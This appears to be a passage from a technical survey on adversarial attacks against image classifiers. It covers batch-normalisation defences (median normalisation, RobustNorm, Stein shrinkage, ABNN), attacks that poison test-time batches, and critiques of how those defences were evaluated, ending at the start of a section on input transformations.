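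In their distribution-invading attack, the attacker submits some malicious images that end up in the same batch as the victim's image. The attacker knows the network's parameters and can see the other images in the batch, but has no access to the training data. The aim is to solve

min over X_mal of L( f(x_victim; μ(X), σ²(X)), y_chosen )

where X is the whole batch, X_mal the malicious part of it and y_chosen the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attacker solves this with a version of PGD. At each step, the attacker recomputes the statistics of the whole batch, classifies the victim's image with them and moves the malicious pixels in the direction that makes the chosen class more likely. The victim's image never changes. In most of the tests, the malicious images could contain any valid pixel values, since nobody needs to mistake them for ordinary pictures.

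Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 images from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, copies of the standard test sets with added noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. When the network only recomputed its statistics, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) made it assign the attacker's chosen class to the victim's image in 25.9% of trials on CIFAR-10-C, 46.8% on CIFAR-100-C and 99.5% on ImageNet-C. With 40 malicious images, the success rate was 92.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 100% on CIFAR-100-C. Methods that also updated scales and shifts were only slightly harder to attack on ImageNet-C.

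An attacker can also try to cause errors across the whole batch. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the unaltered images from 47.8% to 79.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images raised it from 10.7% to 28.0%. The attacker can instead hide a targeted attack by adding a term to the loss that keeps the other images correctly classified. On CIFAR-10-C, this limited the drop in accuracy on those images to about 2%, while the attack still succeeded in more than 75% of trials.

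The attack can work without some of the attacker's advantages. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes in the malicious images to 8/255, 32 of them were enough for near-certain success on ImageNet-C. They also replaced the other users' images, which a real attacker might not see, with pictures from the training set. Success on the noisy part of ImageNet-C then fell from 92% to 64% with five malicious images, but stayed at 100% with ten. They did not test an attacker who lacks the network's parameters, and they expect that attack to be harder.

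The remedies that Wu and colleagues tried all reduce the influence of the test batch or make the network less sensitive to it. One is to mix the two sets of statistics:

μ = τ · stored μ + (1 − τ) · batch μ

σ² = τ · stored σ² + (1 − τ) · batch σ²

The network uses only batch statistics when τ = 0 and only stored statistics when τ = 1. On ImageNet-C, accuracy on the damaged images began to drop only when τ exceeded 0.6. At that value, an attack with 20 malicious images succeeded in about 20% of trials against adversarially trained networks. Using only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack disturbs the statistics most, reduced the attack's success rate further.

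Adversarial training by itself lowered the attack's success rate by about 80% when the batch contained eight malicious images. With 32, the attack again succeeded more than 70% of the time. Even the best combination of remedies could not stop an attacker who controlled enough of the batch. Mixing has a further drawback when statistics are recomputed as a defence against adversarial examples, because the network becomes more like the undefended original as τ approaches 1.

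### A median in place of the mean

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, changed how the layer summarises the batch. For each channel, median batch normalisation computes

η = median of all activations z

ρ² = mean of (z − η)²

and uses η and ρ² instead of the batch mean and variance. It needs no retraining.

One extreme value can move a mean as far as an attacker likes. If four ordinary activations are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and a malicious one is 50, the mean is 11.56 but the median is 2.0. Raising the malicious value to 5,000 would move the mean to about 1,002 and leave the median unchanged. If m of n values are malicious and each lies L above the mean of the ordinary values, the overall mean rises by mL/n, which has no upper limit because L has none. As long as m is less than n/2, the median must lie between the smallest and largest ordinary values.

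The guarantee is limited because the attacker can still move the median within the range of the ordinary values, and because ρ² is still a mean, which a single large activation can inflate. Park and colleagues also tried replacing that mean with a median. This resisted attacks strongly but reduced accuracy too much.

They tested the layer with the distribution-invading attack on the most severely damaged images, again in batches of 200, of which the attacker controlled 40 on the CIFAR sets and 20 on ImageNet-C. In the table, the first figure is for networks that recompute their statistics with a mean, and the second is for networks that use a median.

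| Data | Success of targeted attack | Error on other images, batch-wide attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% → 19.2% | 31.0% → 22.3% | 14.9% → 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8% → 2.8% | 59.8% → 48.6% | 40.1% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8% → 0.4% | 81.5% → 69.7% | 66.6% → 69.6% |

On ImageNet-C, using the median nearly eliminated both kinds of attack but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points in ordinary use. It was less effective on CIFAR-10-C, where the success rate of targeted attacks rose from 7.1% with ten malicious images to 38.3% with 80. Even 80 images are less than half the batch, so the guarantee about the median doesn't translate directly into a guarantee about the classification.

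Park and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which adds a penalty to keep the median of the malicious activations close to that of the others. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C against TENT, an adaptation method that also updates the scales and shifts. The attack succeeded in 7.5% of trials with the penalty and 18.4% without it. The penalty restricts the malicious images when the attacker needs more freedom. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is a poor test of a defence, because a real attacker would use the standard one.

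The white-box results are also open to doubt because part of the measured robustness could come from obfuscated gradients. A small change in an activation usually affects the median only if that activation is the median. The gradient through η therefore reaches only one of the thousands of activations in each channel, which gives gradient-based attacks little guidance.

### An attack without labels

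In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) computed their attack through an ordinary batch-normalisation layer, then used the malicious images on a network that normalises with the batch median instead of the mean. Using the median did little to prevent the rise in errors.

Rifat and colleagues mainly wanted to remove an unrealistic assumption from the attack of Wu and colleagues. To spoil a whole batch, that attack must raise the loss on the other users' images, which requires the true classes of those images. Even an insider would normally see only the network's predictions, and when Rifat and colleagues used those as labels, the attack achieved almost nothing. The basic targeted attack doesn't have this problem because it needs only the class that the attacker has chosen.

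Their replacement, the feature collapse attack, works on the features in the network's last layer. In a well-trained network, the features of each class form a tight cluster. The attack chooses malicious images that push the features of the other images away from the centre of their predicted class, draw the class centres closer together and scatter the features away from their positions before adaptation. The last effect contributes most. The table gives the error rate on unaltered images for networks that recompute their statistics, when a fifth of each batch is malicious and the budget is 8/255.

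| Data | No attack | Wu and colleagues, true labels | Wu and colleagues, predicted labels | Rifat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% |

Mixing in the stored statistics with a weight of 0.8 removed only about a quarter of the damage, leaving the error on CIFAR-10-C at 34.2%.

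The disagreement about medians probably has more than one cause. Park and colleagues let the malicious images take any pixel values, which tends to produce extreme activations that a median is good at ignoring. Images altered by at most 8/255 may produce more ordinary activations that shift the median along with the mean. Rifat and colleagues also tested only batch-wide attacks, so they did not check the large reductions that Park and colleagues found for targeted attacks. An attacker could use the same trick there, computing the targeted attack through an ordinary layer.

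### Statistics for a known amount of noise

An operator can avoid both the large test batch and the dependence on other users by recomputing the statistics in advance, but this requires knowing how the images will differ from the training data. In *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) found a case where the operator knows this because the operator adds the disturbance.

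The case is randomised smoothing, a way of proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change a classification. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each and takes the class that the network predicts most often. If that class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer is the same for every perturbation of length less than

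R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 picture, that covers any perturbation of up to about 3/255 per pixel value.

The proof is useful only if the network classifies noisy images well. Adversarially trained networks generally don't, but Nandy and colleagues found that much of the problem lies in their stored statistics. They took a varied set of clean images, added noise at the level needed for the proof and passed them through the network once to compute new means and variances. They then fixed these values and certified each test image separately. Accuracy under noise with σ = 0.5 changed as follows:

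| Network | Stored statistics | Noise-matched statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training at 4/255 | 0.4% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.1% | 62.4% |

These statistics are fixed before any test image arrives, so an attacker cannot influence them through the test batch. The clean images can come from the training set or the test set with almost the same result.

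The best radius differs from image to image, so Nandy and colleagues also chose the noise level for each image. They tried eight levels with 1,000 noisy copies each, then used 100,000 copies at the most promising level for the final calculation. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against perturbations of limited length had a certified accuracy of 53.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 30.4% at 1.75. The larger radius covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. An ordinarily trained network treated the same way reached only 7.8% and under 0.1% at these radii, so the method supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

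The certificate also doesn't cover the whole system. Nandy and colleagues take the final answer from the original network, with its stored statistics, to preserve its clean accuracy, but the proof concerns the smoothed network with new statistics. An attack could therefore change the original network's answer without changing the smoothed network's. Choosing the noise level for each image creates a similar gap, because an altered image may lead to a different noise level and so to a different smoothed network. An operator could close both gaps by using one fixed noise level and returning the smoothed network's answer, but this would reduce accuracy somewhat and require a lot of computation. Certifying a single ImageNet picture with a ResNet-50 takes up to 110 seconds on one graphics processor.

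## Can a redesigned normalisation layer resist attack after training on clean data only?

Awais and colleagues found that switching to batch statistics raised accuracy under attack in their tests, but it requires a large test batch, so they designed a layer that doesn't use the variance. Two later designs keep the variance but change how the network obtains it. One corrects the estimates with a formula from classical statistics, and the other takes them from a second network. All three train on clean images only.

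### Dividing by the range

Awais and colleagues drew on research suggesting that batch normalisation helps training mainly by stopping activations from growing out of control. Dividing by the standard deviation is only one way to do that. They chose the range instead, the difference between a channel's largest and smallest activation, hoping that it would suppress outliers, including those created by an attack. Their layer, RobustNorm, computes

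y = (x − μ) / r^p, where r = max x − min x

Here μ is the channel's mean over the batch, and p is a fixed power. With p = 1, learning was difficult at the start of training, so Awais and colleagues used p = 0.2, which gave the fastest convergence.

In a channel with a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 1.0 and a range of 8, batch normalisation turns an activation of 3.2 into 1.2. RobustNorm turns it into 0.15 with p = 1 and 0.79 with p = 0.2.

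The small power, p = 0.2, undermines the original argument. A range is always at least twice the standard deviation, so with p = 1 the layer shrinks activations at least twice as much as batch normalisation does. With p = 0.2 it may shrink them less. For example, in a channel with a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 12, batch normalisation divides by 2 and RobustNorm by 1.64. RobustNorm also no longer brings every channel to the same scale, so it does little more than subtract the mean. Doubling all the activations in a channel leaves the output of batch normalisation unchanged but multiplies that of RobustNorm by 1.74.

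Awais and colleagues nevertheless measured large gains. The first four rows of the table are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for ImageNet at a budget of 0.008, about 2/255.

| Network | PGD, batch normalisation | PGD, RobustNorm | Carlini–Wagner, batch normalisation | Carlini–Wagner, RobustNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | 20.8% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 32.2% |
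| VGG-11 | 62.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 61.6% |
| VGG-16 | 51.5% | 79.3% | 30.1% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.4% | 20.5% | 3.4% | 22.8% |

On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell only from 62.9% to 61.6%.

These figures compare RobustNorm, which takes its mean and range from the test batch, with batch normalisation using stored statistics. When both layers use the test batch, which is a fairer comparison, RobustNorm's advantage on ImageNet shrinks to less than two percentage points under either attack. On CIFAR-10, switching a batch-normalised ResNet-38 to batch statistics raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 52.5% under PGD and from 27.5% to 43.7% under Carlini–Wagner. RobustNorm did much better than that under PGD, but under Carlini–Wagner it gained about 16 points, the same as the switch to batch statistics. The starting accuracies differ between the two experiments, so their settings were probably not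 identical.

Awais and colleagues also tried RobustNorm with a stored mean, which works better for small test batches. The ResNet-38 then scored 72.5% under PGD, slightly more than before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the defence works by correcting outdated statistics. The stored mean doesn't change under attack, and the range has little influence, since widening it by 20% would change the divisor by less than 4%. The layer therefore corrects almost nothing. Either PGD accuracy stays high because the layer normalises so weakly that the network learned more robust features, or PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

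### Two attacks that disagree

The results for the ResNet-38 favour the second possibility. RobustNorm's accuracy was 43 percentage points higher under PGD than under Carlini–Wagner, whereas the gap for batch normalisation was eight points. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, while Carlini–Wagner reduces the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score.

Croce and Hein measured how much this choice usually matters. They attacked 43 models trained to be robust, using PGD with each loss. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin, a gap of about four points. The gradient of the cross-entropy shows how a much larger gap can arise:

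∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the other classes i

Here z is the vector of output scores and p is the vector of class probabilities. When the network is nearly certain of the true class y, all the coefficients are close to zero. The margin's gradient has no such coefficients. Because RobustNorm with p = 0.2 lets large activations through, its networks could well produce larger scores and greater certainty. Awais and colleagues didn't report the size of the scores or the networks' certainty.

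Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel and divided its output scores by a constant of up to 1,000, which restored the gradient and made PGD far more effective. The same test on a RobustNorm network would show whether its 72.3% is also due to zero gradients.

PGD's repeated steps also added little to the attack on RobustNorm. Switching from single-step FGSM to PGD lowered RobustNorm's accuracy only from 78.7% to 72.3%, while the batch-normalised network's fell from 49.1% to 20.8%. A small drop can mean that PGD's search for adversarial examples stalled, but it isn't proof, because adversarially trained networks also show fairly small drops.

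The Carlini–Wagner attack, as Awais and colleagues describe it, has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a margin term, so it may have changed some images more than PGD was allowed to. Larger changes could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because they should have hurt the batch-normalised network badly too. Awais and colleagues also don't report how many steps their PGD attack took. The 29.2% is therefore a more credible estimate than the 72.3%, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

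RobustNorm is also exposed to malicious images in the batch, because a single extreme activation sets the range of a whole channel. Park and colleagues used the median to avoid this kind of influence. RobustNorm's small power limits the damage, since an attacker would have to make the range 32 times as wide to halve the outputs for the other images. In the later journal version, Muhammad and colleagues present RobustNorm more modestly, as "first steps towards a solution".

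### Shrinking the means and variances

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, treat the problem as one of estimation, because batch normalisation estimates a mean and a variance for every channel from a limited sample. In 1961, James and Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more means at once from normally distributed data, pulling all the estimates towards zero reduces the total expected squared error, though individual estimates may get worse. Random noise makes the vector of estimates too long on average, and shrinking it corrects for that.

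For a layer with C channels, Ivolgina and colleagues replace the vector of means μ and each variance σᵢ² with

μ_JS = (1 − (C − 2) · s² / ‖μ‖²) · μ

σᵢ²_JS = n/(n + 1) · σᵢ² + k · V

where s² is the estimated variance of the vector of means, n is the number of activations per channel in the batch, and V is the geometric mean of all the channels' variances. The constant k lies between 0 and

4n(C − 1) / ((n + 1)((n − 1)C + 2))

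and the experiments used values at the ends of this interval. The layer then normalises in the usual way. An earlier design by Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu applied the first formula to the variances as well. Ivolgina and colleagues consider that a mistake, because estimated variances follow a gamma distribution rather than a normal one.

Suppose a layer has four channels with nine activations each, and s² is 0.5. The vector of means below has a squared length of 10, so the formula multiplies each mean by 1 − 2 · 0.5/10 = 0.9. The geometric mean of the variances is 2 and the largest allowed k is 0.318, so the layer multiplies every variance by 0.9 and then adds 0.635.

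| Channel | Mean | Shrunken mean | Variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.8 | 16 | 15.04 |

Small variances rise and the largest one falls, which brings the channels closer together.

Real layers have far more than nine activations per channel, so the correction to the variance almost disappears. A batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images at full resolution has 65,536 activations in each channel. With 64 channels, the largest allowed k is about 0.00006. In a deeper layer with 512 channels and 4-by-4 feature maps, it is still only about 0.004.

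The effect on the means depends on what s² measures. In the James–Stein theorem, it is the sampling variance, the uncertainty in each estimated mean, which is also tiny with this much data. If s² instead measures the spread of the means across channels, the formula can shrink them drastically, to about 3% of their value when there are 64 channels and the means average zero. The description by Ivolgina and colleagues fits either reading, but the theorem supports only the first.

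### Results on CIFAR-10

Ivolgina and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with each normalisation layer and attacked it with PGD. Clean accuracy was about 77% to 82% throughout. The table gives accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, for three batch sizes.

| Layer | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard batch normalisation | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Stein correction of means only | 19.6% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
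| Stein correction of means and variances | 27.5% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu | 28.4% | 28.6% | 25.5% |

Correcting the variances as well as the means added 8 to 19 percentage points. The formula can hardly explain this gain if it changes a typical variance by less than half a percent. Either the code made a larger correction than the formula allows, or the networks differed in some other way. For example, some layers may have used stored statistics at test time while others used batch statistics. Ivolgina and colleagues don't specify which kind the layers used.

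Under PGD, the older layer did about as well as the new one, scoring higher at two of the three batch sizes. The older layer shrinks variances towards zero, whereas the new formula raises most of them. These results therefore do not support the claim that the theoretically correct treatment of the variance makes the network more robust. Under FGSM at the same budget, however, the new layer scored three to six points higher.

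### What the theorem covers

The theoretical case for the new layer is a theorem about noisy observations Z = X + Y. X is a vector drawn from a normal distribution around the true means θ, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and Y represents the attack. The theorem assumes that Y is independent of X, has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as in some normal distribution. According to the theorem, the James–Stein estimate of θ always has a lower expected squared error than Z when there are three or more coordinates. A second theorem is a similar result about the variances.

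A targeted attack doesn't meet these assumptions. The attacker computes the perturbation from the image, so it isn't independent of the data, and it can push a channel's mean in a consistent direction. If an attack moves a mean from 2.0 to 2.6, shrinking it by 10% brings it closer to the original, at 2.34, but if the attack moves it to 1.4, the same shrinkage takes it further away, to 1.26.

Even for independent noise, the theorem needs a limit on the noise's strength. Ivolgina and colleagues mention such a limit in their discussion, but the theorem itself doesn't include one. Suppose that Y has variance v and acts only along the direction of θ. When θ is long, the error of the James–Stein estimate minus that of Z is approximately

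(C − 2) · (2v − (C − 2)) / ‖θ‖²

This is positive whenever v exceeds (C − 2)/2, and shrinking then makes the estimate worse. With 64 channels, the limit is 31 times the sampling variance of a channel's mean. If the 65,536 activations in the earlier example were independent, a shift of a tenth of a channel's standard deviation would equal about 26 sampling standard deviations. Its square would be about 655 times the sampling variance, far above the limit.

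The published proof also wrongly uses Jensen's inequality to put an upper bound on the average of 1/‖Z‖⁴, when the inequality gives a lower bound. With three or four channels that average is infinite, so the upper bound cannot hold. The theorem about variances allows k to be any sufficiently negative number, but an extremely negative k would produce extremely negative variances, and the error would grow with k². These problems don't affect James and Stein's original result, which doesn't involve an attack.

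Ivolgina and colleagues also tested the layer with random noise intended to match the theorem. At their 3% noise level, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 30% with standard batch normalisation and 60% to 62% with the Stein layer. But the noise density they give is a Cauchy distribution, which is not sub-Gaussian in the theorem's sense because extreme values are so common that it has no mean or finite variance. The experiment shows that the Stein layer handles occasional very large disturbances better than standard batch normalisation does, which is useful but different from resisting an attack.

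Better estimates wouldn't be enough to make a network robust anyway. Walter and colleagues refitted the stored statistics on adversarial examples and got almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

### Does a larger variance make the network smoother?

Ivolgina and colleagues' second argument concerns the factor L = |γ| / √(σ² + c) by which a layer with fixed statistics amplifies a signal. They claim that the Stein correction always increases the variance, which lowers L and makes the network respond less to perturbations. However, the correction raises only variances below about four times the geometric mean, and in the numerical example it lowered the variance of 16. For a channel of typical variance in the deeper layer described above, L would fall by less than 0.2%.

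The network also learns γ during training, so it can cancel the reduction by learning a larger γ. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes the more direct approach of limiting the size of γ itself, which caps how much the layer can amplify a signal.

Controlling every layer still wouldn't control the whole network, as Soleymani and colleagues' theorem on exponential growth with depth shows. They add that the conclusion also holds when batch normalisation adds a small positive constant to the variance, which is the same kind of change that Ivolgina and colleagues make with k · V. The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't show that Stein-corrected networks are fragile, but it does show that a smaller L in each layer is not enough to prove them robust.

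### An attack that couldn't use its whole budget

The PGD attack on CIFAR-10 took five steps of 1/255, which together can change a pixel value by at most 0.0196, about two-thirds of the 0.03 budget. Ivolgina and colleagues also tested budgets of up to 0.3, about 15 times that maximum change.

The Stein layer's accuracy with batches of 64 fell from 32.1% at a budget of 0.03 to 8.4% at 0.3. With the reported settings, an attack starting from the original picture would have given the same accuracy at every budget, so this attack must have started from a random point within the budget or used other settings. With a random start, a larger budget mostly adds random noise, which is a much weaker test than a full search.

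Ivolgina and colleagues used a better step size on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Each of the five PGD steps was a fifth of the budget, so the attack could reach the limit. The score was mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. With batches of eight, the Stein layer scored 68.8 without an attack, 38.1 under FGSM at 0.03 and 10.4 under PGD. Standard batch normalisation scored 68.1, 9.4 and 1.8 on the same tests. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, the Stein layer's accuracy fell less, from 43.3% under FGSM to 32.1% under PGD. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the larger fall on Cityscapes is what one would expect if the short steps had weakened the CIFAR-10 attack.

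The standard network on CIFAR-10 was also unusually fragile. A single FGSM step at 0.03 reduced its accuracy to at most 0.3%, whereas the batch-normalised ResNet-20 of Awais and colleagues kept 48.3% at 0.02. Part of the difference between the layers may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

### Statistics from a second network

RobustNorm and the Stein layer still take at least some of their statistics from features that the attacker has altered. To counter this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) resample the statistics to make them unpredictable. Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, instead obtain them from another network.

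Their design, ABNN, passes each input through two networks in parallel. The target network learns the task. The substitute network was trained earlier on a different, larger dataset, and its weights stay frozen. After each block of convolutional layers, the target's features z_t pass through an adaptive layer that also uses the substitute's features z_s:

z_t′ = γ_s · [ σ(z_s) · (z_t − μ(z_t)) / σ(z_t) + μ(z_s) ] + β_s

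The layer replaces the mean and standard deviation of the target's features with those of the substitute's. It then applies a scale γ_s and shift β_s, which a small trained component computes from the substitute's features. For example, an activation of 3.2 in a target channel with a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 normalises to (3.2 − 2.6) / 1.2 = 0.5. If the substitute's mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.8, the layer turns this into 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8, before the scale and shift.

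Lo and Patel expect the substitute's statistics to stay cleaner because an attacker focuses on the target network and the substitute learned from different data. But a white-box attacker can compute gradients through both networks. The substitute in their image experiment is a VGG-19 with batch normalisation and standard ImageNet training, and such networks are easy to attack.

Even with clean statistics, the layer could only undo shifts that affect a whole channel. If an attack makes a feature appear in the wrong part of the picture without changing the channel's overall mean and standard deviation, the false pattern passes through the layer.

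### How ABNN compares with adversarial training

Lo and Patel attacked the entire system with five-step white-box PGD. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for images and a much larger network for videos on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 clips showing 101 kinds of action, with a substitute trained on another video dataset. They compared the system with standard PGD adversarial training for images and, for videos, with adversarially trained OUDefend, which adds a component that removes perturbations from the features.

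| Data and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | ABNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 93.4% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 0.0% | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| UCF-101, none | 93.0% | 62.0% | 68.3% |
| UCF-101, PGD at 1/255 | 0.0% | 58.6% | 43.4% |
| UCF-101, sticker | 7.0% | 13.6% | 24.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ABNN was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images but 20.1 points less accurate under attack. On videos, it was 6.3 points more accurate on clean inputs and 15.2 points less accurate under attack. Even though it was trained only on clean data, ABNN was also 24.7 points less accurate on clean videos than the undefended network.

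The sticker attack is the only test in which ABNN came out ahead. It runs PGD inside a rectangle that covers a tenth of the frame, like a printed sticker that someone could place in a real scene. OUDefend was trained on small changes spread over the whole frame, so its poor result fits the usual finding that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. ABNN makes no assumption about the kind of attack. But it still misclassified about three-quarters of the videos with stickers, and Lo and Patel didn't compare it with a network trained on stickers.

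ABNN's clearest advantage is how little computation its training needs. Let N be the computation for one forward or one backward pass through a network. ABNN needs 2N for the forward pass, because the input goes through both networks, and N for the backward pass, because only the target network is trained. Each training step therefore takes 3N, compared with 2N for ordinary training. Adversarial training with five attack steps takes 2N · (5 + 1) = 12N, four times as much as ABNN. OUDefend takes 24N because its extra component doubles the computation in every pass.

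This calculation assumes that the two networks are equally large and leaves out training the substitute, though developers can reuse one substitute for many tasks. It also leaves out classification, where ABNN takes about 2N per image and a network trained with the standard PGD method takes N. A service that classifies enough images would therefore use up what it saved in training.

Faster adversarial training further weakens the case for ABNN. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues took about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and its network kept 46.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Although the networks differ, ABNN kept 31.5% under a weaker attack, so it probably offers less robustness without saving computation.

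### Obfuscated gradients in a differentiable network

Lo and Patel argue that ABNN cannot cause obfuscated gradients because an attacker can compute gradients through every part of it. Many input transformations lack this property, and their apparent robustness often vanishes once an attacker works around them. But a gradient that can be computed isn't always useful, for example when a network is very confident.

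Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found an extreme example in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with a learning rate of around one millionth. The denoiser was fully differentiable and had a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients to flow.

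PGD with 50 steps and five restarts then lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. But when Boytsov and colleagues used an approximation in the backward pass to get round the misleading gradients, the attack succeeded nearly every time. They repeated the result without failure on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using several kinds of classifier.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness if the defence also includes randomness. Boytsov and colleagues built a system that chose at random among three such networks, each with an adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for the system.

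These networks differ from ABNN, whose accuracy fell much further under just five steps of PGD, so the example doesn't show that ABNN obfuscates its gradients. But it refutes the argument that a differentiable design can't obfuscate them. Lo and Patel could have tested the claim with more attack steps, a different loss and attacks that don't use gradients. The defence depends on the substitute's statistics staying stable, so an adaptive attacker could also add a loss term that pushes them away from their clean values.

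### Stronger tests

None of the papers that introduced the three layers reports a result under AutoAttack, and no independent team seems to have published one. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) provides an example of a fuller evaluation. It tests networks trained with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, an alternative to ordinary adversarial training. Such a penalty could make gradients small without making the network robust, so the evaluation needed attacks that would expose this.

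The first check increased the attack budget until accuracy reached 0%. If accuracy stays high when the attacker can change an image almost without limit, that suggests the attack is failing. Another check added PGD steps at a budget of 4/255 until accuracy and loss stopped changing. AutoAttack then supplied targeted attacks and one that uses no gradients. A more exhaustive version of AutoAttack took over five times as much computation but raised the success rate by only 0.08%, which makes it less likely that the standard version missed many adversarial examples.

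## Do input transformations survive an attacker who knows about them?

Developers can put an input transformation in front of almost any classifier. The first published results looked very good, but in most of those tests the attacker ignored the transformation or accounted for only a small part of it.

### Five transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet. The simplest was cropping and rescaling. They cut 30 random 90-by-90-pixel squares from each 224-by-224 image, enlarged each square to full size and averaged the network's predictions. This changes the perturbation's position and scale from those the attacker planned for.

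Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, spaced 1/7 (about 36/255) apart, so most changes of 8/255 disappear in the rounding. But if pixel values are spread evenly, about 22% of them are close enough to a rounding boundary for the change to push them across it, and each of those moves by 36/255. The average change is still 8/255, but it is concentrated in fewer pixels.

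JPEG compression represents each 8-by-8 pixel block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the weights of the finest patterns most heavily. Guo and colleagues used a quality setting of 75 out of 100.

Total-variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest picture that agrees with the rest. It solves

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row with the values 0.50, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.53, these differences sum to 0.15, and flattening the row removes them while barely increasing the first term. The differences across a real edge, such as 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, sum to 0.6, but the edge tends to remain because removing it would move the kept pixels far from their original values.

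Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs. It replaces each 5-by-5-pixel patch with the closest match from a database of a million clean patches or, in the random version, with one of the ten closest. The result contains none of the pixels the attacker altered, but the attacker can still influence which patches the algorithm picks.

Guo and colleagues first considered a grey-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network but not the transformation. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 40% to 60% of the attacked pictures correctly after cropping, and 30% to 40% after total-variation minimisation or quilting. It could not have scored above 76%, its accuracy on clean pictures. After they retrained the network on transformed pictures, quilting defeated 80% to 90% of attacks. These were transfer attacks, however, because the attacker had built the adversarial examples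 on the original network. When the attacker built them on the retrained networks instead, the best defences classified at most about half of the pictures correctly.

They also compared the retrained networks with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against several other networks. DeepFool, one of the attacks in the table, repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary.

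| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| FGSM, repeated | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

Guo and colleagues concluded from the DeepFool row that their defences were 18 to 24 times as robust as ensemble adversarial training. The comparison favours their defences because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but didn't know the transformations. That network had also trained only on FGSM examples, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that such training can leave a network defenceless against attacks that take repeated steps.

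### Random resizing and padding

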